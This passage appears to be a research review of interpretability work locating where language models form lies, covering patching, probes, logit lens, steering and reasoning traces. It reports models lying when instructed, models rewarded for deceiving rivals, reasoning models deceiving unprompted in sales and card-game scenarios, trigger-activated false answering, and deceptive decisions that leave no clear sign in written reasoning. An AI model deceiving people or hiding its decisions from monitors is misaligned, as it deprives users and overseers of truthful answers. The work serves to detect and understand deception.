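Campbell and colleagues also varied the number of tokens at which they patched the 46 heads. With the original lying prompt and scientific facts, they got these results:

| Tokens patched | Accuracy of the lying model |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Answer position only | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 20 | 81.1% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |

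Patching the answer position alone hardly changed anything, so much of what these heads contribute happens at earlier tokens. Attention in later layers can still bring in information from the unpatched tokens, and the model still lies. In an instructed lie, then, the later layers at least carry information from earlier tokens to the answer position, but the experiment doesn't show whether that information is a finished answer or the instruction to lie.

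The main patching result raises the same question. The heads in layers 19–23 may only bring in the instruction, and a later layer may combine it with the truth. Patching alone can't rule this out, but a long delay is unlikely because many of the probes reverse by about layer 23. By that depth, the outputs of some heads already depend on both the truth and the instruction.

As a further check, Campbell and colleagues used a method that removes information about truth from a layer's activations, so that no linear probe can recover it. They applied it to the last 15 tokens, again in five layers at a time. For most groups, accuracy did not noticeably change. The largest effects came from layers 19–23 and 25–29, or 24–36% of the model's depth. This agrees with the patching results on where the important processing happens. But in lying runs, removing information about the truth also removes information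 about the prescribed answer, so the test can't show which of them the model was using.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the reversed signal could represent the truth of the statement, an intention to lie, or the word the model is going to produce, but they don't claim to know.

### Three stages in smaller models

In Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers, the reversal comes at the end of three stages:

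- At layers 8–9 (25–28%), the activations for the same statement under the honest and lying instructions suddenly move apart.
- At layers 13–14 (41–44%), true and false statements form separate groups under both instructions.
- From about layers 13–15, the honest and lying truth directions turn from parallel to perpendicular, and by about layer 19 (59%) they are opposite.

The two directions start out parallel, which supports the idea that the model estimates the truth before it reverses the answer. However, they begin to diverge almost as soon as true and false statements separate, so any stage at which the model represents the truth in the same way under both instructions lasts only a layer or two.

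Qwen-1.8b-chat, a much smaller model, goes through the first two stages, but its truth directions don't turn and remain almost parallel up to the last layer. It also never lied in response to the one lying prompt tested. In Qwen-14b-chat, which lied most of the time, the truth directions turned only part of the way.

Some link between the turn and the lie is unavoidable, so the link alone doesn't show that the turn causes the lie. The final vector determines the answer, so if a model gives the same answers under both instructions, its final vectors must also separate true from false statements in much the same way under both, at least along the direction that decides between "True" and "False". The cosine at the last layer is therefore mostly another measure of whether the model lied. The depth at which the cosine starts to fall is more informative, because the output doesn't determine it.

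*Interpretability of LLM Deception* (2024) reports the same three stages in 20 chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In every model tested with patching, the few layers and heads responsible for lying were in the third stage. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, reduced lying effectively only when applied to third-stage layers.

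### The same turn with 156 lying prompts

Most of these results depend on a few lying prompts. For *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) wrote 156 lying prompts and tested them on three recent models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In that model, the cosine between the two directions began to fall at around layer 9 of 32 (28%), and the directions were nearly opposite in the later layers.

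To give each prompt a single score, they took the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half:

r = max (c_i − c_j), with i in the first half and j in the second

A complete reversal from 1 to −1 gives r = 2. The average for lying was 1.45. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels "true" and "false" at random 10,000 times, they almost never got a value that high.

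The score is less reliable as a general detector of reversals. It is always based on the largest drop, so even random fluctuations produce a positive value. The average for sycophancy was 1.16, but shuffled labels gave a value at least that high about 63% of the time. As a control without a reversal, Yang and colleagues compared questions the model knew with questions it got wrong. That comparison averaged only 0.88 but still passed the shuffling test. For lying, though, the score was high and also passed the shuffling test.

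Yang and colleagues also looked for the heads responsible by patching heads from lying runs into honest ones. The heads with the largest effects were in layers 13–15 (41–47%). Patching a handful of them produced most of the effect on the answer, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. As they patched more of the important heads, the truth direction also turned further. They conclude that the turn and the lie share a cause, not that the turn produces the lie.

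In this experiment, Yang and colleagues copied activations averaged over lying runs, rather than activations from a lying run about the same statement. This helps with the question that Campbell and colleagues' patching left open. An average over many true and false statements can contain the instruction to lie, but not the answer to a particular statement. The important heads therefore seem to bring in the instruction, and the model must combine it with the truth in those layers or later ones. In this model, MLPs or somewhat later heads may do the reversal itself.

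When the model tried to lie and failed, its activations resembled those of successful lies along the direction that separates honest from lying instructions, but resembled those of honest runs along the direction that separates successful from failed lies. So a model can represent the instruction to lie without reversing its answer.

### Does an early peak mean a late switch?

Long and colleagues inferred that the answer is reversed in the late layers because their probes worked best near the middle of the network. But those probes predicted the prescribed answer, so the peak in accuracy could equally mean that the model has decided on its answer by the middle layers.

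Yang and colleagues used the same Llama model, so the cosine measurements help to choose between these readings. The honest and lying truth directions begin to diverge around layer 9, but they should stay parallel until about layer 22 if late layers switched the token. The heads that matter most for lying are in layers 13–15, where the probes peak. Both findings fit an early decision much better than a late switch.

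Long and colleagues' detailed results also show no sign of a new answer signal in the late layers. In the Llama model's lying runs, the accuracy of a probe designed for both affirmative and negated statements rose from 59% at layer 10 to 79% at layer 14, then stayed within about three points of 79% up to the last layer.

The results for the Gemma model are less clear. In lying runs, the accuracy of the same kind of probe fell from 87% at layer 24 (57% of the network's depth) to 75% at layer 32 (76% of its depth), while in truthful runs it stayed at about 85%. One possible reason is that Gemma often disobeyed the instruction to lie, still judging 44% of negated statements correctly. The answer forming in its late layers therefore often differed from the one it was told to give, which the probe had to predict. The fall may also be specific to this type of probe, because an ordinary linear probe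 didn't get worse between the same two layers. The published figures stop at layer 32 of 42, so they cover little of the last third of the network.

Their sparse-autoencoder results are consistent with the instruction arriving early. In the Llama model, the average features under truthful and deceptive prompts diverged most sharply between layers 10 and 16 (31–50%), while truthful and neutral prompts produced nearly the same features at every layer. However, Long and colleagues averaged over whole datasets of true and false statements, so differences between "True" and "False" answers largely cancel out, leaving mainly the effect of the instruction. In Gemma, this effect was strong from layer 16 to layer 32 (38–76%), so some late layers still represent the instruction, whether or not they use it.

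Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran causal tests in the same setting. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct (48%), they identified the features that contributed most to a truth probe and the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. The two lists had little in common. Among the top 100 features on each, only 12 were the same. They then removed small groups of features from runs with the lying instruction:

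| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 54 features on both lists | 27% |
| 16 features on both lists | 13% |
| 16 features important only to the probe | 6% |
| 16 random features | 1% |

The model therefore uses some of the information the probe reads at this layer, but many features that help the probe have little effect on the answer.

In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This suggests that the features already supported the answer "True" and that the reversal had taken place before layer 20. Tiwari and colleagues interpret the features as carrying a truth signal. But if the features represented the truth of the statement and later layers reversed it, removing evidence that a statement is true should have made a lying model more likely to answer "True".

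This is only weak evidence, because in this experiment the model gave the correct answer 40% of the time despite being instructed to lie, and in those cases there was no reversal to locate.

### What is left for the late layers

The studies used different measurements, but their results can be put on one scale:

| Model | Result | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70b-chat | Patching attention restores the most honest answers | 19–23 of 80 | 24–29% |
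| LLaMA-2-70b-chat | Truth probes on single heads reverse | about 23 of 80 | 29% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Truth directions turn from parallel to opposite | 13–19 of 32 | 41–59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Truth directions begin to diverge | about 9 of 32 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Heads with the largest effect on lying | 13–15 of 32 | 41–47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Probes for the prescribed answer peak | 14 of 32 | 44% |
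| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Probes for the prescribed answer peak | 21 of 42 | 50% |

The heads that Huan and colleagues found to matter for lying in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 39–54%, are in the same range.

Part of the difference between the large LLaMA model and the smaller ones may come from how the reversal was measured. Campbell and colleagues probed the outputs of single heads, which show what a layer is adding. The cosine uses the whole residual stream, which also includes everything earlier layers added. If the stream already holds a truth signal of strength 2 and the heads begin to add the prescribed answer with strength 1, a probe on those heads would reverse immediately, but the cosine for the stream would still be 0.6. Measurements of the stream may therefore place the reversal several layers after the model has started to compute it.

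On either measurement, the reversal comes before the last third of the network. For simple true-or-false lies in these models, this rules out the main claim of the deceptive-output explanation, that late layers receive the truth and replace it with a falsehood. Its other claim, that the model has machinery specific to lying, could still be right for the middle layers, although Yang and colleagues saw a similar reversal when a model had to swap one person's left and right for another's. Lies that a model has to invent may form later. The reversal can also come later in some true-or-false tasks. In a game described in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes fitted on truthful runs still read the truth correctly at the middle layers of lying runs, and their readings reversed only in later layers.

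The late layers still contribute much of the answer directly. Campbell and colleagues applied the unembedding to each layer's attention output to measure how much it directly adds to the difference between the "True" and "False" scores. Layers before 40 (50% depth) added almost nothing. Most of the difference came from layers 45–75 (56–94% depth), in both honest and lying runs. So the heads in layers 19–23, which can change the answer from false to true, hardly affect the token scores directly and instead change what later layers add to them.

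A simplified example shows how a layer can supply much of the score without choosing the answer. Suppose that an early layer sets a signal s to +1 for "True" or −1 for "False", and that 30 later layers each add 0.1 × s to the lead of "True". The final lead is

30 × 0.1 × s = 3s

In a lie about Paris, s is −1 and the lead is −3. Patching the early layer to change s to +1 raises the lead to +3, without changing how the late layers work. Replacing the contributions of five late layers with those from an honest run raises the lead only to −2, and the model still answers "False".

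The example also shows that the patching experiment by Campbell and colleagues could have missed a reversal spread thinly over many late layers, because they patched only five layers at a time. The stronger evidence against such a reversal is that the probes and truth directions change sign before those layers.

This division of work fits the next-token explanation well, because the late layers turn a signal into token scores in the same way for honest answers and lies. The answer is usually settled before the late layers, as the formatting explanation predicts, but that explanation understates their role. Besides adjusting the model's confidence, they create much of the score difference that makes it produce "False". Campbell and colleagues measured only attention, so the late MLPs' share of that difference is unknown.

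## Where is a lie formed when the model must invent one?

A true-or-false question has only one false answer, but "What is the capital of Australia?" has many. To lie convincingly, the model has to work out that the question calls for a city, avoid Canberra and choose another plausible one. In true-or-false tasks, the switch from the true answer to the false one mostly happens before the late layers, but when the model must invent a lie, it could choose the particular falsehood later.

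The model may not need a separate step to choose which lie to tell. If the layers only lower the score of the true answer, "Canberra", and leave "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth" with similar scores, random sampling of the next token determines which city it names.

### Candidate lies before the reply begins

Huan and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in one word and to "tell a lie or deceive the user", then asked for the capital of Australia. The template tokens that chat software adds between the question and the reply are the same whatever the question is. The logit lens gave these results:

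| Position | Favoured before the final layer | Favoured at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Question mark | "Canberra", with high confidence | The marker that ends the user's turn |
| Template token, three before the answer position | "New York", "Sydney" or "Perth", with less confidence | "assistant", the next word of the template |
| Answer position | Not described | "Melbourne" |

Huan and colleagues call this pattern rehearsal. The model seems to have shifted from the true answer to false cities before the answer position, but the city it finally named was not among the three it had favoured earlier. So the model may commit to naming a false city before it selects which one. This is a single example, although Huan and colleagues report similar patterns with other prompts and questions.

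The table is also relevant to the next-token explanation because it shows that late layers can hold information about a token several positions ahead. At the first two positions, the vector favours a possible answer until the final layer, where it switches to the token that comes next. This pattern resembles the division between "workspace" and "motor" layers in Anthropic's Claude models.

### From the question to the lie

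Huan and colleagues switched off parts of the model to find out which computations the lie depends on, and averaged the effects over 200 examples. A second model scored each reply, giving convincing lies the highest scores, implausible lies and gibberish lower ones, and the truth the lowest.

| Intervention | Layers where it most reduced lying | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Set MLP outputs at the template tokens to zero | about 1–15 | 3–47% |
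| Stop the template tokens attending to the subject, such as "Australia" | about 10 | 31% |
| Stop them attending to the words that ask for a lie | about 11–12 | 34–38% |
| Set attention outputs at the answer position to zero | about 13 | 41% |

These results suggest that the template tokens gather the subject and the instruction, MLPs help combine them, and the answer position reads the result. The order of the first two steps is uncertain because the experiments blocked attention in five neighbouring layers at a time, so a block centred on layer 10 shares most of its layers with one centred on layer 11 or 12.

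An attention head in layer 13 can read only what the first 12 layers have written at earlier positions. If "Sydney" first appears at a template token in a later layer, the answer position can't read it at layer 13, so that rehearsal can't contribute to this step. The first 12 layers may already have written the information that matters in a form the logit lens can't decode, and the visible city names may be a by-product.

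Huan and colleagues also tested single heads in layers 13 and 15, and only a few of the 64 had much effect on lying. Yang and colleagues found that the most important heads for lying about whether a statement is true were in layers 13–15 of the same model. Inventing a false answer and reversing a true-or-false verdict therefore seem to depend on heads at about the same depth, though not necessarily the same heads.

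The late layers' contribution is less clear. Huan and colleagues describe layers 15–30 as "postprocessing the sketch of a lie", based partly on a "lying signal" that measures how far each layer's vector points in a direction associated with lying. The signal is strongest in those layers, but the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added, so a strong signal doesn't show that the late layers produced it.

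Their steering experiment is more informative. Adding a vector that points towards honesty in layers 10–15 raised the share of honest answers under a lying instruction from 20% to 60%. A two-dimensional plot of the activations shows that later, unsteered layers moved them further towards those of honest answers. The late layers therefore seem to have continued in whichever direction the middle layers had set. If they replaced truth with falsehood, they should have pushed the answer back towards a lie.

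The interventions leave one place for a late choice, the answer position, where the model would have to choose between Sydney and Melbourne. Huan and colleagues switched off MLPs at the template tokens but not there, so the late MLPs at that position could make the choice without affecting any of the results in the table.

In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the layers involved in lying extend further into the late layers, which begin near layer 19 of 28. The paper's text gives the range as layers 13–23 (46–82%), while the figure caption gives the critical layers as 10–20 (36–71%). Both ranges overlap with the late layers, so the evidence for an early decision is weaker for invented lies than for true-or-false lies.

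### Is the pathway specific to lying?

The model rehearses true answers as well as false ones. Huan and colleagues' project page shows "Canberra" appearing repeatedly when the model is told to be truthful, so rehearsal alone doesn't support their conclusion that the model uses template tokens as a scratchpad only when it lies. False cities, however, appear at the template tokens only in the lying run.

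The main evidence for the claim comes from repeating the ablations in honest runs. Switching off attention at the template tokens did little harm. Switching off the MLPs also did little harm, apart from a dip at layer 2. Huan and colleagues attribute the dip to their automatic scoring failing to recognise a differently worded true answer. However, the same ablation also reduced lying most at layer 2, so some of that reduction may come from general disruption.

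A more serious problem is that lying demands more of the model than answering honestly. "Canberra" is available at the question mark, so in an honest run the answer position may not need the template tokens. A lying run also has to use the instruction. If an ablation blocks the instruction, the model gives the true answer, which counts as a failure in the lying condition and a success in the honest one. Any instruction that changes the usual answer could produce the same contrast.

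A fairer control would be a harmless request for the same replies, such as "Name an Australian city that isn't the capital". Some of the prompts Huan and colleagues used are already close to this. In one, they ask the model to "provide an incorrect answer" without mentioning deception.

Evidence from other tasks also counts against a pathway used only for lying. Yang and colleagues saw a similar reversal with left and right, which they take as a possible sign of a general mechanism for transforming representations. But they looked for the responsible heads only in lying runs, so lying and the left-right task could still use different heads.

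*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* measured how strongly each of 216 connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B affected instructed lying, judging whether statements are true, and sycophancy. The effects on any two tasks correlated at 0.97 or higher. Much of the machinery involved in lying is therefore also used when the model only judges a statement.

Switching off the heads shared by the last two tasks raised the model's sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on facts barely changed (69% to 70%). These heads help the model resist false claims, so removing them makes it less truthful. But in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, removing 12 heads made Llama more truthful. A head that matters for lying can contribute to the falsehood or carry information about what is true, and the fact that two tasks use the same head doesn't show which role it plays.

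Huan and colleagues chose the 12 heads one at a time. They first found the head whose removal reduced lying most, then the head that reduced it most in combination with the first, and so on. They used questions on which the model made errors less than 10% of the time when honest and lied more than 90% of the time when told to. Their measure of lying was

P(lying) = 1 − P(true answer | instruction to lie)

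Gibberish would not lower this number, so the fall to the ordinary error rate means the model gave the true answers. To show that the heads are used only for lying, the experimenters would also have had to test them on honest tasks that need a similar change of answer.

### Do lies settle later?

If inventing a lie takes more work than recalling a fact, the model's prediction might settle in a later layer. Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, tested this mainly on Zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model. They gave it sentences to complete and kept those that it completed truthfully or falsely as instructed. At each layer l, they used the logit lens to obtain a probability p_l(v) for every token v, and then calculated two quantities:

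entropy(l) = −Σ p_l(v) log p_l(v)

KL(l) = Σ p_final(v) log [p_final(v) / p_l(v)]

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a layer's prediction is from the final one, and is zero when the two are identical.

The probability of the token the model eventually produced rose earlier and higher when the model told the truth than when it lied. From the middle layers onwards, entropy was lower for truths than for lies. KL divergence started higher for truths but fell earlier and faster. The results were similar for two Llama chat models and with the tuned lens. The differences were larger for statements about cities and much smaller on a dataset where the model often lacked the relevant knowledge.

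Dombrowski and Corlouer think that most of the effect comes from there being more ways to lie than to tell the truth. Suppose that only nine cities are possible answers, Canberra and eight others, and that the model divides the false share equally among the eight. Suppose also that it follows both instructions equally well, giving 80% of the probability to permitted answers at a middle layer and 96% at the final one:

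| | Honest, middle layer | Honest, final layer | Lying, middle layer | Lying, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 80% | 96% | 20% | 4% |
| Each false city | 2.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 12% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.32 | 0.36 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| KL to the final layer (bits) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

The lying run has much higher entropy, and its most likely token reaches only 12%, although the model follows its instruction just as strongly. At the middle layer, the logit lens would rank "Canberra" first in the lying run, even though false cities together have 80% of the probability. Someone who looked only at the top token would conclude that the lie appeared later than it did.

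The number of options also explains why KL starts higher for truths. If an early layer gives all nine cities the same probability, its KL is 2.81 bits in the honest run and 0.05 in the lying run, because the honest run's final prediction is sharper and so further from a flat one. But the number of options doesn't explain why truths then converge sooner, since the KL at the middle layer is the same in both runs. In a real model, the false cities aren't equally likely, and later layers may still be ranking them. The earlier convergence of truths is some evidence that choosing a lie takes more layers, but it comes from descriptive comparisons without statistical tests.

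A true-or-false task has only one wrong answer, so a model equally committed to truths and lies would have the same entropy for both. Dombrowski and Corlouer suggest using such tasks to remove the effect of the number of options.

Both these results and the rehearsal depend on the logit lens, which can miss a great deal. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained small GPT-2 models to answer truthfully by default and falsely after a trigger. The lens recovered the suppressed truth from the middle layers in only 5–15% of cases. Nyoma attributes this to the mismatch between GPT-2's intermediate vectors and the unembedding. The model may therefore still represent the truth during a lying run even if the lens doesn't show "Canberra".

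Nyoma also counted how many different tokens the lens ranked first across the upper layers of the smallest GPT-2. The count was higher for lies and separated them from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92. It separated lies from the answers of a model trained only on falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.97. That model also gave wrong answers, so the number of possible falsehoods probably doesn't fully explain the higher count. More tokens may rank first when a model has learned both a true and a false answer, although the trigger itself could also cause this.

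### When the lie is settled in the text

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and every later token can depend on the text already written. Such a model could recall the truth in one sentence and choose a falsehood in the next. The layers at the answer position would then do little more than copy that falsehood.

Lies seem to take more reasoning than truthful answers. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone indifferent to the truth. Truthful answers took 10% fewer reasoning tokens than lies in Gemma-4-e4b, 51% fewer in GPT-OSS-120B and 68% fewer in Qwen-3.5-9b. Gemma skipped reasoning altogether in 28% of its truthful runs and 6% of its lying ones.

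The indifferent role took about as many tokens as lying in two models and more in the third, so the extra length isn't specific to lying. Morales and colleagues had expected the indifferent role to take the fewest, since a speaker who doesn't care about the truth doesn't need to work it out. Token counts also can't show when the model settled on its answer.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured that more directly. They put four reasoning models in situations where deception would pay, such as selling a defective car or bluffing in a card game, without telling them to deceive. They then cut the reasoning off after a given sentence k, let the model continue from there 50 times, and calculated

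rate(k) = deceptive continuations / 50

jump(k) = rate(k) − rate(k − 1)

Merrill and Srivastava treat a sentence in the model's reasoning as a point of commitment if it raises the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points, for example from 10 of 50 to 35 of 50. They found at least one such point in 16% to 58% of deceptive traces, depending on the model, and the first came on average 57–67% of the way through the reasoning. In these traces, a lie became much more likely well before the answer. The other deceptive traces had no such jump, so deception may have become likely gradually or been likely from the start.

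The sentence in which a model commits to a lie depends partly on random sampling. The same activations might have led to an honest sentence, and if so, no layer had already determined that the model would lie.

When a model reasons in text, the question of which layers form the lie also moves to an earlier token, because some layers still have to make the deceptive sentence likely. Merrill and Srivastava found small sets of attention heads, between 0.8% and 8.3% of the total, that help do this. When they replaced these heads' activations with ones from an honest continuation, the average probability of each token in the deceptive sentence fell by 46–75% in the card game used to select the heads and by 31–77% in the other four situations.

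A model's decision to deceive doesn't always show in its written reasoning. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside and asked them to recommend an honest or a deceptive option. Another model then read the reasoning, with any explicit statement of the decision removed, and predicted the recommendation. It was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest but only 53% of the time when it was deceptive.

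The second figure is better than chance, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as no better. The reader recognised roughly half of the deceptive decisions but labelled only about 3% of the honest traces deceptive, whereas random guessing would have labelled half of each deceptive. This suggests that the deceptive decisions it missed left no clear sign in the text.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, decoded the final answers of two large reasoning models from their activations long before a reader could identify them from the text, especially on easy recall questions. As with true-or-false verdicts, though, a probe may be detecting only the next word rather than a decision.

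*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated these two possibilities in honest reasoning. It examined Qwen3.5-4B just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. At the last layer, a probe identified the candidate about to be mentioned 97% of the time but the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance. The same pattern held from layer 20 of 32, where the probe identified the upcoming candidate 63% of the time. At layer 16, it could identify neither.

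For this model and task, the late layers represented the next name much more clearly than the planned answer, as the next-token explanation predicts. A test on Qwen3-8B gave the opposite result: the final answer was easier to read than the next mention. But Han and colleagues also changed the questions, the positions and the type of probe, so they couldn't tell which change caused the reversal.

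## Do the final layers still hold the truth while the model states a falsehood?

To lie, a model has to score the false answer above the true one at the final layer, but it doesn't have to remove the truth from the residual stream. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the truth could pass through the late layers alongside the false answer. We can look for it there with probes, but only if we know whether a probe detects the truth or the answer the model is about to give.

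### Models that make mistakes only for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make predictable errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In one task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. After "14 + 25 = 49", the model should answer "True" for Bob and "False" for Alice. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 such tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

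They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still identified the correct answer, even though the model was now giving Bob's answer. In later layers, the results were less predictable, and some probes matched the model's false answers instead.

The truth might have faded in those layers, or the probes might have learned to detect something other than the truth. To find out, Mallen and colleagues trained a new probe on Bob's prompts, using the correct answers as labels. This probe could still recover the truth at the final layer, where its AUROC on hard questions was 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts.

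Bob's answers are sometimes correct, so a probe could in principle get a good score by reading them. A probe trained on Bob's answers, however, scored only 0.53 against the truth. The new probe therefore closed nearly all of the gap between reading Bob's answers and reading the truth in Alice's prompts:

(0.862 − 0.53) / (0.867 − 0.53) ≈ 98%

These averages cover very different tasks. On a task about regional capitals, Bob picks the largest city, which is right so often that his answers alone score 0.89. Several tasks ask whether Bob *thinks* something is true, so the model may be correctly reporting a mistaken belief. The models also learned Bob's errors from examples, not from an instruction to lie.

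Before running their experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered a "chameleon" hypothesis, in which a model represents only the truth (or a typical speaker's view) in every context and adjusts its output to fit the speaker. This resembles the deceptive-output explanation but doesn't specify which layers make the adjustment. Probes trained on Bob's answers didn't switch to the correct ones on Alice's prompts, so information about Bob's answer seems to be present even when the model answers truthfully. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because some of Bob's rules depend on simple properties of the text. In one task he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words, and a model might detect such words whoever is speaking.

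### How one vector can hold both

The unembedding uses very little of the final vector to choose between two answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, point out that if a model may answer only "True" or "False", its choice depends on a single number:

m = (u_True − u_False) · h(L)

This is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False", where u is each token's row of the unembedding matrix and h(L) is the final vector after normalisation. The model favours "True" if the difference is positive and "False" if it is negative. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, but this choice depends on only one direction in that space, so anything the vector holds at right angles to that direction has no effect on the answer.

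Suppose that the final vector has a component of ±3 along the answer direction and a component of ±2, for the truth, along a second direction perpendicular to it:

| Statement | Instruction | Answer component | Truth component | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Be honest | +3 | +2 | "True" |
| Paris is in France | Lie | −3 | +2 | "False" |
| Paris is in Italy | Be honest | −3 | −2 | "False" |
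| Paris is in Italy | Lie | +3 | −2 | "True" |

A probe that reads only the second component always recovers the truth. A probe trained only on the honest runs can mix the two components and therefore rank true statements below false ones in the lying runs. With weights of 3 and 2, for instance, it gives "Paris is in France" a score of 9 + 4 = 13 in the honest run but −9 + 4 = −5 in the lying run.

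Villuri and colleagues found another way a model's answers can fail to reflect what it has computed. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe at layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The model's m, here the lead of "yes" over "no", was always positive but tended to be larger for valid conclusions (AUROC 0.887). Moving the threshold for "yes" above zero raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

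A shifted threshold can't explain a systematic lie, in which a model answers "False" to every true statement and "True" to every false one. In that case, m ranks the true and false statements in the wrong order, and no threshold can correct that. A probe that reads the truth the same way in honest and lying runs has to use something other than m.

### A game with an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* tests this with a game in which a model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the value and supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model must answer with one of the two letters. Both the letters and their meanings change from trial to trial, so the value can't be inferred from the letter alone.

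When the flag is 1 and this code applies, the prescribed answer is K to an ally and L to a rival. The truth and the prescribed answer always match on ally trials, so a probe fitted only on ally trials could be detecting either one. The study's term for this is *perfect aliasing*.

On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, which fixes the relation between the probe's two scores. Here are four rival trials with invented probe scores:

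| Trial | Secret bit | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

For the secret bit, trials 1 and 2 should score higher than trials 3 and 4. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order (0.6 is greater than 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the correct order is reversed, so three of the four pairs are right and the AUROC is 0.75.

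Every pair that counts for one label counts against the other, and a tie gives each of them half. The two scores therefore always add up to one:

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

This holds for any probe on any set of rival trials, whatever the model does internally. The study checked it on 751 combinations of model and layer and found no deviations beyond rounding error, which confirms that the code works but is not evidence about the models. An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Someone who reported only the first number might conclude that the model had hidden the truth.

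### The truth at the final layer of a lying model

To separate the labels, the study fitted a second probe on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label. Some of the models had learned the game through reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a true answer to an ally and +1.5 for a false one to a rival. Others only had an instruction to deceive rivals. These are the AUROCs for the secret bit at the final layer, on rival trials that neither probe had seen:

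| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies only | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (mean of three training runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

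In every row, one linear probe can read the secret bit perfectly from the final vector. In the rewarded Gemma model, this was possible at layer 4 and every later layer.

The ally-only probe had about 350 training examples and the second probe about 700, and the study didn't compare them with equal amounts of data. But too little data probably doesn't explain the ally-only probe's failure. It would push the AUROC towards 0.5, not 0, and in each of the models that reversed, the same probe was perfect at some earlier layer.

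The second probe also isn't the first with its sign reversed, which would give the two a cosine similarity of −1. In the rewarded Gemma model the cosine was 0.98 at layer 4 and 0.53 at the final layer. The invented example with components of 3 and 2 gives almost the same value as the final layer, because the angle between a probe that uses both components and one that uses only the truth is

cos = 2 / √(3² + 2²) = 0.55

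Mistral's final-layer cosine was similar, at 0.59, yet its ally-only probe still recovered the truth. This may be because Mistral hadn't learned to lie properly. It gave rivals the same value every time, which was false about half the time by chance. In the example, this would hold the answer component at +3 on all rival trials. The probe's scores would then be 9 + 4 = 13 for one value of the bit and 9 − 4 = 5 for the other, which is the right order. If this is what happened, the second signal follows the answer the model gives rather than the one the rules prescribe. The study didn't keep the comparison needed to settle this.

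The ally-only probe also shows roughly where in the network the reversal happens. In one training run of the Gemma model, the probe's AUROC on rival trials fell from 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 (62% of the way through the network) to 0.008 at layer 27. In the Llama model, it fell from 1.000 at layer 13 of 32 (41%) to 0.000 at layer 18 (56%). Both changes were complete before the last third of the network. The Qwen model's reversal came somewhere between 50% and 83%, so part of it may have happened in the late layers.

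### A perfect probe can still mislead

Another experiment shows that a probe's results can depend heavily on which honest examples it was fitted to. It used a simpler version of the game, in which Llama-3.1-8B answered with the digit itself, and varied the instruction to deceive rivals across 15 wordings while keeping the model's weights fixed. When the study fitted a new ally-only probe for each wording, the AUROCs for the truth at the final layer ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The range narrowed to 0.875 to 1.000 when it applied the probe from one wording unchanged to the other 14.

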